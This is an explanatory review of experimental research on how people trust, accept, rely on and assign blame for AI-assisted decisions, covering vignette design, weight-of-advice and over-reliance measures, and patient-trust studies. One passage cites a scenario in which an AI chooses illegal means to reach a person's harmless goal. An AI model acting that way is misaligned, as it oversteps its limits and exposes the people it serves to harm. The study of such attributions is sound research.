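# Trust, acceptance and responsibility in AI-supported decisions: evidence from simulated decision experiments

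## How an experiment on AI-supported decisions works

In an AI-supported decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Judges setting prison sentences, lenders granting mortgages and doctors reading scans have begun to work this way. Researchers want to know whether people trust such decisions, whether they accept them, and whom they hold responsible when one goes wrong. Real cases that end in harm are rare, and researchers cannot rerun one with a single detail changed, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with written scenarios, mock trials and simulated tasks.

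For example, a radiologist might read a breast scan that an AI system rates as harmless. The radiologist agrees, and the patient's tumour goes untreated for another year. The radiologist is the decision-maker, who receives the advice and makes the final choice. The AI is the adviser, the patient is the person affected, and the company that built the system is the developer. An observer, such as a juror or a study participant, judges the case afterwards without having decided anything in it.

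Experiments have to distinguish trust, acceptance and reliance, which people conflate in everyday talk about such a case. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser or a decision will serve one well under uncertainty. Acceptance is willingness to use an AI system, to let others use it on one's own case, or to go along with the resulting decision. Reliance is behaviour, namely acting on the AI's advice. Each can occur without the others. A radiologist at the end of a long shift may rely on a system without trusting it, and a patient may accept an AI reading because the alternative is a three-month wait.

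There are also different kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility is how far someone judges that a person or thing brought about the outcome. Moral responsibility is how much blame or praise someone deserves for it, and liability is legal responsibility for the harm, as a court would decide it. An observer can consistently believe that the AI's reading caused the missed tumour, that the radiologist deserves little blame because any colleague would have agreed, and that the hospital must still pay.

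### Vignettes and simulated decision tasks

A vignette is a short written scenario in which the researcher randomly varies some details. In one version of the radiology case, the AI classifies the scan as harmless and the radiologist agrees. In another, the AI flags cancer and the radiologist overrules it. The descriptions of the patient, the tumour and the delay are identical in both versions. Participants then rate how much they trust the decision or how much blame each party deserves. Most participants read as observers, though some vignettes ask them to imagine being the doctor or the patient. The method is cheap and can describe harms that would be unethical to cause in an experiment.

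In a simulated decision task, participants make their own decisions with AI advice, but those decisions have no real consequences for others. Researchers often simulate the AI too, writing its advice in advance so that they can control exactly when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran such a task with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms alongside suggested scores on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

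The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than wrong suggestions with none, so the gap combines the help from a right suggestion with the harm from a wrong one.

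### What random assignment allows one to conclude

Suppose 200 people take part in the vignette study, and a computer randomly assigns each one to read one of the two versions. The two groups will differ a little in age, temperament and past dealings with doctors, but only by chance. If their average ratings of blame differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the researcher can conclude that the changed detail caused the difference. That conclusion covers only the average response of these participants to this text. The experiment doesn't show whether it also holds for other people or in real hospitals.

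When the factor of interest was not assigned at random, an experiment cannot by itself show that the factor caused the result. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through flight scenarios and varied how far the pilots had to answer for their performance. This imposed accountability made no significant difference. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them more careful, but the same pattern would appear if careful pilots were more likely to feel accountable. The radiologists' experience raises the same difficulty, because experimenters cannot assign years of practice at random.

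Some experiments use a between-participant design, in which each person sees one version and the researcher compares groups. Others use a within-participant design, in which each person sees several versions and serves as their own comparison. Dratsch and colleagues used a within-participant design, giving each radiologist both right and wrong suggestions. Differences in general skill largely cancel out in this design, so researchers can learn a good deal from a small sample. However, earlier cases may influence later ones, and a participant who sees two versions may guess what the study is about.

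Either design fails if participants overlook the detail that was changed. Researchers therefore add a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed the change and understood it as intended. If half the readers of the radiology vignette cannot recall whether the doctor followed the AI, a finding of "no difference in blame" is weak evidence that following the AI has no effect on blame.

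### Reading an effect size

With enough participants, even a trivial difference will be distinguishable from chance, so readers also need to know how large the difference is. The most common measure is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary around their group's average.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, provide a convenient example. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them a piece of advice, and let them guess again. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds (the man weighed 164). Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the figure, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The outcome was the weight of advice, the share of the distance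 from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves. It averaged 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label. The standard deviations, 0.37 and 0.35, combine to about 0.36, and so

d = (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.36 ≈ 0.42

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.42 would mean that a random person from the algorithm group would score higher than a random person from the human group about 62% of the time, against 50% if the label made no difference. The label shifts the average, but the two groups still overlap heavily. Because d has no units, it allows rough comparisons between studies that use quite different scales. It does not measure practical importance, which depends on what is at stake.

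### Building a factorial vignette

A vignette that varies one detail answers only one question, so a factorial vignette varies several at once, in every combination. *In AI We Trust* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019), an early application of the method to AI advice, used seven factors with two versions each, which gives 128 scenarios. Ashoori and Weisz, both at IBM, wrote a sentence for each version of each factor and combined these sentences into scenarios. The table shows the average trustworthiness rating for each version of each factor, on a scale from 1 to 4.

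| Factor | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Meal plan: 2.4 | Prison sentence: 2.0 |
| Who decides | Person with AI advice: 2.3 | AI alone: 2.2 |
| Who trained the AI | Data scientists: 2.3 | Automated process: 2.1 |
| Reasons for the AI's output | Open to inspection: 2.4 | Black box: 2.1 |
| Information on training and testing | Available: 2.4 | Unavailable: 2.0 |
| Decisions about other people | Visible: 2.3 | Not visible: 2.2 |
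| The AI's confidence in its output | Visible: 2.3 | Not visible: 2.2 |

Each participant rated two scenarios, one about a meal plan and one about a prison sentence, so the stakes varied within participants. The other six factors were set at random. Ashoori and Weisz recruited 362 people online and excluded 42 who failed questions about what they had read. The remaining 320 gave 640 ratings, only five for each scenario. This small number matters little because the analysis tests each factor across all 640 ratings rather than comparing single scenarios. For example, it compares 320 ratings of an AI with information about its training with 320 ratings of an AI without it. A manipulation check showed that the stakes differed as intended, with participants rating the stress of a bad outcome at 3.7 out of 7 for the meal plan and 6.3 for the prison sentence.

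Information about training and testing made one of the largest differences, 0.4 points (d of roughly 0.6). The difference in trustworthiness between decisions made by a person and by the AI was small enough to be due to chance. Crossing the factors also reveals interactions, in which the effect of one detail depends on another. Participants gave higher ratings if data scientists had trained the AI and it decided alone, but who trained it made no difference to trustworthiness when a person decided.

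The stakes result needs careful interpretation because a prison sentence differs from a meal plan in much besides its stakes. For example, a judge imposes a prison sentence as punishment. The ratings also date from before the public had any everyday experience of AI chatbots. They show how a factorial vignette works but are a poor guide to what people think now.

### Attribution theory and the locus of causality

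When participants divide responsibility between a radiologist and an AI, they are explaining an event, and psychology has an established theory of how people do that. *50 Years of Attribution Research* (Rudolph and Reisenzein, 2008) traces attribution research back to a book that the psychologist Fritz Heider published in 1958. Heider observed that people attribute the result of an action either to the person who acted or to the surroundings. A missed tumour, for example, may be due to a careless doctor or to a blurred image. The locus of causality is where someone places the cause, either inside or outside the actor.

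Locus alone did not separate causes finely enough. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, recounts how he and others added two more properties in the 1970s, stability and controllability. Someone may succeed in rowing across a lake because the lake is narrow or because the wind helped. Both causes are external, but they differ in stability, since the lake will still be narrow tomorrow and the wind may change. Fatigue and lack of effort are both internal and both vary over time, but they differ in controllability, since people can control only their effort. Weiner reviewed studies that had looked for these properties in ordinary people's judgments. Nearly all found locus, and most found the other two, though the evidence came largely from success and failure in exams, games and similar tasks.

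Weiner also objected to the term "locus of control", and his objection still applies. Many psychologists use the term as if internal causes were always controllable, but a pupil who fails mathematics for lack of aptitude fails from an internal cause that the pupil cannot control. The term "locus of causality" avoids this confusion. The distinction between internal and controllable causes also matters for blame. If one radiologist misses a tumour through exhaustion and another misses it because they didn't bother to look, both causes are internal, but few observers would judge the two radiologists alike.

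An AI adviser is hard to place in this scheme. When a radiologist follows a wrong AI reading, the error has both an external cause, the reading, and an internal one, the decision to follow it. An observer who understands the facts can therefore attribute the error to either, and the choice may depend largely on whether the radiologist could have checked the reading.

The nearly identical term "perceived locus of causality" has a different meaning in self-determination theory, an account of human motivation, where it concerns a person's reasons for acting. In *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, Ryan and Connell (1989) studied children's reasons for what they do. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) call the locus internal when people experience their behaviour as self-determined and external when something compels it. A radiologist who follows the AI only because the hospital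 insists has an external locus in this sense, regardless of what caused the harm.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Three findings about reliance set the questions for much of the later work, and on first reading they contradict one another.

Automation bias means following automated advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. It first attracted attention in aviation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated monitoring aid. The instruments contradicted the aid's advice on six occasions, and students with the aid followed the advice on 3.92 of them on average. They had learned beforehand that the aid was fallible and the instruments were not, and in the manipulation check all of them remembered that the instruments were accurate. The aid also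 made students less watchful. They missed an average of 2.44 of six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Even so, students with the aid handled more of the 100 events correctly overall, averaging 88.67 compared with 83.68.

Algorithm aversion means giving less weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played the role of a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real applicants had gone on to do. Participants were randomly assigned to see the results of a statistical model's forecasts, their own, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The model forecast more accurately, but participants who had seen its results,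 including its errors, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them.

Algorithm appreciation, the reverse, means giving advice more weight because an algorithm produced it. The weight-guessing experiment is the standard example. Logg and colleagues found the same effect when people forecast the chart positions of songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and on average the researchers expected algorithm aversion.

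Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but participants who had seen no track record mostly preferred the model. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cite this paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues never claimed. Appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters.

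After ten good suggestions in a row, the radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues tested misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Like our radiologist, they were professionals with their own readings to defend, which ought to have made them more averse to the AI's advice.

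## Measuring trust, acceptance and responsibility

Dratsch and colleagues recorded how radiologists scored each mammogram, which shows how often a wrong reading followed a wrong suggestion from the AI system. The scores do not show whether the radiologists trusted the system, whether they would have accepted it in their own clinics, or whom they would have blamed for a missed tumour. Researchers have to quantify trust, acceptance and responsibility, and some apparent disagreements between studies arise because they do so in different ways.

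### Questionnaires and choices

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people ten statements about an AI fact-checking system they had just used. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their trust score was the sum, which could range from 10 to 50. The average was about 33, slightly above the midpoint. One statement read "I would characterise the AI system as honest", and others concerned the system's competence and its developers' intentions. Two were negative, such as "The AI system is NOT truthful in providing information to me". Researchers reverse the scores on such items before adding them up, so that a higher total means more trust. But two reversed items out of ten do little to catch careless answers, because a participant who strongly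 agrees with everything still scores 42.

Four of the ten statements were about whether participants would feel comfortable relying on the system or acting on its information, which is closer to acceptance than to trust. A participant who thought the system was honest and competent but would still check everything it produced would get a middling score, as would one who doubted the system but would use it anyway.

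A single question is a cruder measure of trust than a questionnaire, but researchers can repeat it throughout an experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had participants solve 30 problems with an AI's advice and asked after each one how much they trusted the AI to help them, from 0 to 10. This let the researchers track how trust rose with the AI's successes and fell with its mistakes, which one questionnaire at the end cannot show.

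To measure acceptance, researchers either ask people how willing they are to use an AI system or offer them a choice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants chose between a model's forecasts and their own, with money at stake. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* reports an experiment in which 806 participants chose between a human and an algorithmic adviser in medicine and finance. Unlike a rating, a choice forces people to give something up, but the result depends on the alternative offered.

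### Weight of advice

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, receives advice of 140 and changes the guess to 120. The weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20 / 40 = 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

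Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). This is a benchmark for advice in general, because they counted estimates from one person, several people or an algorithm as advice. The weight is too low if people want to be accurate, because averaging two independent estimates, which gives advice a weight of 0.5, is usually more accurate than relying on either. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's.

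How the adviser was described mattered most. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded good. The weight of 0.45 that Logg and colleagues found for an algorithm is therefore about what one would expect for any adviser who sounds competent. Bailey and colleagues could not rule out publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more easily, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

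If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula's denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, small changes in the estimate can produce extreme weights. For example, a first estimate of 100, advice of 102 and a final estimate of 106 give a weight of 3. Some researchers ignore the signs of the differences, so a person who moves from 100 to 80 after advice of 140 scores 0.5 instead of −0.5, as if they had moved towards the advice. Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone compromised, or that half the group ignored the advice and the other half copied it.

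### Agreement and switching

Our radiologist chooses between "harmless" and "cancer", with no points in between, so the weight of advice is of little use there. For decisions between categories, researchers use two simpler measures. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person changed their decision to match the advice, counting only cases where their first decision differed from it.

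Researchers can calculate a switch rate only with a sequential protocol, in which the participant decides alone, sees the advice and then decides again. In a concurrent protocol, the advice appears together with the case, so there is no first decision to compare with the final one. Warren and colleagues used a concurrent protocol, so it is unclear whether a participant who used the AI's verdict changed their mind or already agreed with it.

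*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty used a sequential protocol, in which people make their own decision before they see the advice, and four used a concurrent one, in which they see the advice from the start. Some used both. Making people decide first is also a known technique for reducing over-reliance, called cognitive forcing. Sequential experiments may therefore underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in workplaces where the AI's output is on the screen from the start.

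### Why agreement is not appropriate reliance

In a hypothetical experiment, two radiologists, Ana and Ben, each read 20 scans with advice from an AI, which is correct for 15 scans and wrong for five. Both follow the correct advice on 14 scans, but Ana follows the wrong advice on four and Ben on only one. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject. If each scan has only two possible readings, rejecting wrong advice means getting the answer right, so Ana reads 15 scans correctly and Ben reads 18.

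| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 18/20 = 90% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Over-reliance | 4/5 = 80% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Under-reliance | 1/15 ≈ 7% | 1/15 ≈ 7% |
| Accuracy | 15/20 = 75% | 18/20 = 90% |

Ana agrees with the AI more often than the other person does, but she is right less often. Her accuracy of 75% is what she would have achieved by approving all of the AI's advice without reading it. A researcher who treated the agreement rate as a sign of good teamwork would wrongly rank Ana higher.

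Even the rate of over-reliance depends on which cases the researcher counts. Suppose Ana also read each scan before seeing the advice. Her first reading differed from six of the 15 correct pieces of advice and two of the five wrong ones, and she then switched to the advice in five of the six cases and one of the two. In three of the four cases where her final answer matched wrong advice, she had already made the same mistake herself. Srinivasan and Thomason count only wrong advice that the person initially disagreed with, which would put Ana's over-reliance at 1/2, or 50%. The definition in Raees and Papangelis's appendix has the same numerator but divides by all initial disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong, which gives 1/8, or 12.5%. Over-reliance percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the denominators match.

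Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten use a definition that Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, based only on the advice and the final decision. On this view, all four of Ana's agreements with wrong advice are over-reliance.

Another ten take the appropriateness view, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these cannot show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. It uses two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to correct advice (5/6 for Ana). Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first resists wrong advice (1/2 for Ana).

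The remaining two studies take the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's influence helps or harms people's decisions. Following the AI's advice, Ana corrected five of her readings and changed one from right to wrong, which raised her accuracy from 55% to 75%. She benefited overall, even though she accepted most of the wrong advice.

The appropriateness view seems best suited to testing whether people can judge advice, and the dominance view to deciding whether a hospital should buy the system. All three views assume that each case has a right answer and that the person either accepts or rejects the advice. As Raees and Papangelis note, this assumption fits poorly with generative AI, where a doctor might keep half of a drafted report and rewrite the rest.

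### Trust scores as a stand-in for reliance

Raees and Papangelis argue against inferring reliance from trust questionnaires, although these are easier to run than tasks with known right answers. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, even when both are wrong. They may also distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Most importantly, a trust score sums up a general impression, while relying appropriately on a system means judging each piece of advice separately.

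Warren and colleagues measured both participants' trust in an AI system and how often they used its verdicts. Participants judged eight claims. For each claim, the AI gave a verdict of true or false, with documents they could open as evidence. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research, and they used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. The correlation between trust and use was 0.425, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.18, so differences in trust account for about 18% of the variation in use.

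Even this modest correlation may overstate how well the questionnaire tracks behaviour. Some of its items asked about willingness to act on the system's information, which is nearly the behaviour in question, and participants answered them after the task, when they already knew how often they had used the verdicts. The paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups of participants, which are very hard to reconcile with a positive overall correlation because the groups had similar average trust and use. A sign error in the group correlations seems likely, because the paper's other results fit the positive overall correlation, with more trusting participants using the AI's explanations more and the evidence less.

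Srinivasan and Thomason report much higher correlations between trust and switch rate, from 0.80 to 0.95. However, they averaged the cases at each level of trust before calculating the correlations. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so these correlations don't show that a person's trust score predicts their behaviour that accurately.

Their results for doctors are more informative. The doctors diagnosed patients using written symptoms and advice from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. Where they had initially disagreed with the AI, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Doctors therefore tended to follow more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, when they trusted it more. A trust score gives some indication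 of how much advice a person will follow, but little indication of whether they will follow the right advice.

### Separate ratings and fixed totals

Responsibility usually involves several parties, and researchers can measure it in two ways. Participants either rate each party separately, for example on a scale from 1 to 7, or divide a fixed total of 100% among the parties.

The two methods can give different answers even when observers' judgement of the person has not changed. Suppose an observer rates the radiologist's blame at 6 and the AI's at 2. In another version, where the AI seems more culpable, the observer rates the AI at 4 and the radiologist still at 6. As a share of the total, the radiologist's blame has dropped from 75% to 60%.

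In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo used both methods to study whether an AI that seems to have a mind attracts blame and draws it away from people. The AI in these scenarios does the harm itself instead of advising anyone, but the measurement problem is the same. In one experiment, 163 participants read about an AI that put important people first in the queue for vaccines, or one that censored important news. For some participants, the AI was described as having a name, a height, hobbies and a dog. Participants rated each party's fault separately. In another experiment, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and divided 100% of the blame among five parties. In this experiment, the AI described as having a mind was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar.

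| Party | Separate rating (1–7), plain AI | Separate rating (1–7), AI with a mind | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, AI with a mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | – | – | 31.0% | 30.1% |

Giving the AI a mind increased the blame it received under both methods. Participants blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed total of blame. In the separate ratings, the company's blame rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

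Some of the fall is arithmetic, because if the AI's share grows by 4.4 points, the other parties' shares must fall by 4.4 points in total, whatever participants think of them. That doesn't explain why only the company's share fell, but the evidence for that fall is weak. The p-value was .045 in a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual threshold of .05. The scenarios also differed between the experiments, so the rating method may not be the only reason the results differed. Joo recommends caution because the results were sensitive to how blame was measured, and notes that an earlier study found a similar split between the methods.

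Separate ratings seem better for measuring moral responsibility, because two people can each deserve full blame for the same harm. Asking people to split a fixed total makes more sense for liability, where a court may have to divide one sum of damages. In either case, a smaller share does not by itself show that observers have excused anyone.

### Causality, blame and locus

"Responsible" is ambiguous, so many researchers ask more specific questions. In the radiology case, they might ask how far the radiologist caused the delay in treatment, how much blame the radiologist deserves, whether the radiologist could have foreseen the harm, and whether the harm would have happened without the radiologist. They can then ask the same questions about the AI. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy used items of this kind in their driving experiments on AI advice, described in PsyPost (2023). In the larger experiment,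 746 participants rated both a driver and an AI assistant on responsibility, blame or praise, causality and a counterfactual item.

Answers to these questions can differ. If the radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway, the harm would have happened without the AI, though an observer may still feel that the AI contributed. If the developer knew that the system often failed on dense breast tissue and told nobody, the developer could foresee the error and the radiologist could not. But the answers sometimes agree. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes a scenario in which a person set a harmless goal and an AI chose illegal means to reach it. Participants rated the AI higher than the person on causality, blame, foreseeability and the counterfactual.

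Researchers can also estimate causal responsibility without asking for anyone's opinion. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer adapted a mathematical model that predicts how much a human contributes to the outcomes of an automated system, and compared its predictions with the behaviour of 400 participants. For example, a radiologist who signs whatever the AI proposes has no influence on the readings, even though their name is on every report. This kind of measure captures actual influence, and observers may assign blame quite differently.

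Researchers can measure locus of causality with an existing questionnaire, the revised Causal Dimension Scale, in which respondents rate the properties of an outcome's cause. *Exploring Perceptions of Control Within Offender Cognition and Recidivism Paradigms* lists the average reliabilities of its four parts: locus of causality (.67), stability (.67), personal control (.79) and external control (.82). These are values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of items go together and has a maximum of 1. The same paper describes the four parts as dimensions of "locus of control", the usage Weiner objected to. The locus part has three items, each answered from 1 to 9, and higher scores mean more internal causes. *Should We Really Be Afraid of “Weakness”?* reports an alpha of .66 for it. On the usual interpretation, about a third of the variation in such scores is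 noise, so an experiment needs more participants to detect a given effect on locus.

The locus score has a further weakness when an AI gives advice. A radiologist who thinks that the AI's reading and their own haste both caused an error can only answer somewhere in the middle of a scale from external to internal, and a radiologist who has no idea what caused it may give the same answer. An answer at the external end could refer to the AI, its developer or a blurred image.

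Researchers often average several items into one index of responsibility, as in a vignette experiment on AI-supported legal decisions. Averaging reduces random error, but it can hide which judgment changed. For example, one group of observers might rate both a radiologist's causal role and blame at 6 out of 7. A second group, told that the radiologist had only 30 seconds for each scan, might rate the causal role at 6 but the blame at 3. The average would fall from 6 to 4.5, and the researcher would report that time pressure reduced responsibility, although it reduced only blame. This can happen even when Cronbach's alpha is high, because a high alpha shows that people who give high ratings on one item tend to do so on the other, which can be true even if the changed detail affects only one of them.

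The Causal Dimension Scale's scores for locus and personal control should also be kept separate, because combining them would hide the difference between the exhausted radiologist and the careless one.

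## Scenario studies of trust when a professional uses AI

Most patients never see the AI system that their doctor consults. They hear a diagnosis, may learn that software contributed to it, and have to decide whether to trust the decision and act on it. Vignettes suit this situation fairly well because a participant who reads about a consultation knows roughly as much about the technology as a real patient would.

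*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two scenario experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 participants. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Each participant imagined being the patient in four consultations at an eye clinic: a screening for diabetic damage to the retina, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of disease risk from eye images, and a glaucoma follow-up. The doctor was always a stranger, so that participants would not think of their own doctor.

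### What the AI does and when the doctor looks at it

The first experiment varied the type of support. One group read about descriptive support, in which the AI highlights features in the retinal images and the doctor interprets them. A second group read about diagnostic support, in which the AI also suggests a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviews before making the final one. A third group read about a doctor who used no AI. Participants stayed in the same group for all four consultations, and none of the texts revealed what the AI had found or whether the doctor agreed with it.

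Participants rated their trust in the medical decisions on three items from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Without AI it was 5.28, significantly higher than with diagnostic support but not significantly different from descriptive support. Participants also considered the provider less trustworthy when the AI suggested a diagnosis (4.93) than when it gave descriptive support (5.40). They were also more likely to think the provider would overlook their particular circumstances, a worry psychologists call uniqueness neglect. The difference in uniqueness neglect was no longer significant when the researchers included people who had failed the manipulation check.

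In written comments, several participants said they wanted the doctor to reach a view before looking at the AI's output. The second experiment therefore also varied whether the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together (concurrent use) or assessed the images first (sequential use).

| Doctor's use of AI | Trust, study 1 | Trust, study 2 | Willingness to follow advice, study 1 | Willingness to follow advice, study 2 |
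|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive, concurrent | 5.37 | 5.51 | 5.62 | 5.89 |
| Diagnostic, concurrent | 5.00 | 4.87 | 5.42 | 5.38 |
| Descriptive, sequential | – | 5.54 | – | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic, sequential | – | 5.35 | – | 5.67 |

In concurrent use, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with descriptive support. In sequential use, the difference was only 0.19 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of the type of support thus depended significantly on timing (P = .007 for the interaction). Descriptive support also raised trust above the level for a doctor without AI, a gain the first experiment had not found. Participants evidently objected to the AI proposing an answer before the doctor had one, not to doctors using AI in general.

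Many explained in their comments that they expected a tired or hurried doctor to pass on whatever the AI suggested, and one wanted doctors to "not be primed by the AI's suggestion". The fear is reasonable, because the radiologists in the mammography experiment often misread images that came with a wrong suggestion. Schaffernak and colleagues also point to a mock-jury study in which jurors were easier on a radiologist who had read the scan once before seeing the AI's output.

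But in the sequential scenarios, the doctor both made an assessment and told the patient about it before turning to the AI. One participant was reassured "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". The experiment can't separate the effect on trust of an independent reading from the effect of hearing about it. If a hospital adopted sequential reading without telling its patients, it might gain accuracy but no trust.

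The sample also limits the result. Participants were about 25 years old on average, about 70% were women, and most were employees studying part-time, whereas glaucoma and diabetic eye disease mainly affect older people. In the second experiment, 189 of the 850 respondents were excluded because they misremembered how the doctor had used the AI. The pattern was the same when they were included and held across all four consultations, so careless reading does not explain it.

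### Lower trust without clear refusal

Participants also rated how likely they were to follow the medical advice, a measure of acceptance. In the first experiment, this likelihood did not differ significantly between the groups. In the second, it was lower for concurrent diagnostic support than for concurrent descriptive support (5.38 against 5.89), but the interaction between type of support and timing was not significant (P = .07).

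Willingness seems to have fallen along with trust, but less far and less reliably. Assuming equal group sizes, the reported test statistics correspond to a drop from descriptive to concurrent diagnostic support, in Cohen's d, of roughly 0.4 for trust and 0.2 for willingness in the first experiment, and 0.7 and 0.5 in the second. These values compare the drop with the variation in participants' averages over four consultations.

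Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Willingness was measured with a single item, which is noisier than a three-item scale, and many participants answered near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. The scenarios may also have contributed. All four consultations ended with a worrying finding that called for action, so following the advice was the cautious choice even for someone who doubted how the doctor had reached it.

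If the radiologist and the AI instead both call a scan harmless, the cautious choice for a patient with doubts is to ask for a second opinion. The same loss of trust could then lead many more patients to reject the decision, and Schaffernak and colleagues expect this. For now, their results mean that a clinic cannot infer trust from compliance, because patients may accept the treatment and still think less of the decision.

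### Human, human with AI, and AI alone

Many studies compare a human professional, a professional with AI and an AI alone, without distinguishing between kinds of support. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, asked 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine a visit to a health centre. Each participant read 12 vignettes, one for each arrangement in cardiology, orthopaedics, dermatology and psychiatry. The AI was a chatbot that either supported or replaced the doctor.

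Trust was highest for the doctor alone, lower for the doctor with AI and lowest for the AI alone. Satisfaction, willingness to disclose information and willingness to follow the treatment fell in the same order. Trust was lower in psychiatry than in the other disciplines in all three cases, and the difference was largest for the doctor with AI. Riedl and colleagues suggest that patients expect a psychiatrist who consults an AI system to pay less attention to them, but they did not test this.

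The arrangement accounted for 44% of the variance in trust, compared with 5% for the discipline. The 44% figure is not comparable with results from between-participant experiments, because the statistic leaves out stable differences between people. The within-participant design may also have enlarged the effect itself, since reading 12 such similar texts makes the comparison obvious. The data are from 2022, before chatbots were widely used.

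*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, König and colleagues, 2023) found a different ranking. Participants played a manager who receives advice, so they judged the adviser and were not the people affected by the decision. In the first experiment, 170 people received a shortlist of 12 out of 103 job applicants and learned that it came from a human resources employee, an automated system or the two working together. In the second, 154 people received a similar shortlist of employees for a bonus.

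Participants given a gender-balanced shortlist trusted the automated system less than the human adviser, by 0.72 points on a 5-point scale (1 to 5) for job applicants and 0.55 for bonuses. They trusted a human working with a system about as much as the human alone, with differences of 0.01 and 0.10 points. Across all shortlists, participants trusted this combination more than the automated system (d = 0.73 and 0.71).

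The samples were too small to show that the two levels of trust are equal. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.46 to 0.48, so the true gap could be nearly half a point in either direction. Human involvement restored trust even though participants learned nothing about what the human did. That person might have checked every applicant or just forwarded the list. Kares and colleagues warn that human involvement may shield a system from scrutiny without improving its decisions.

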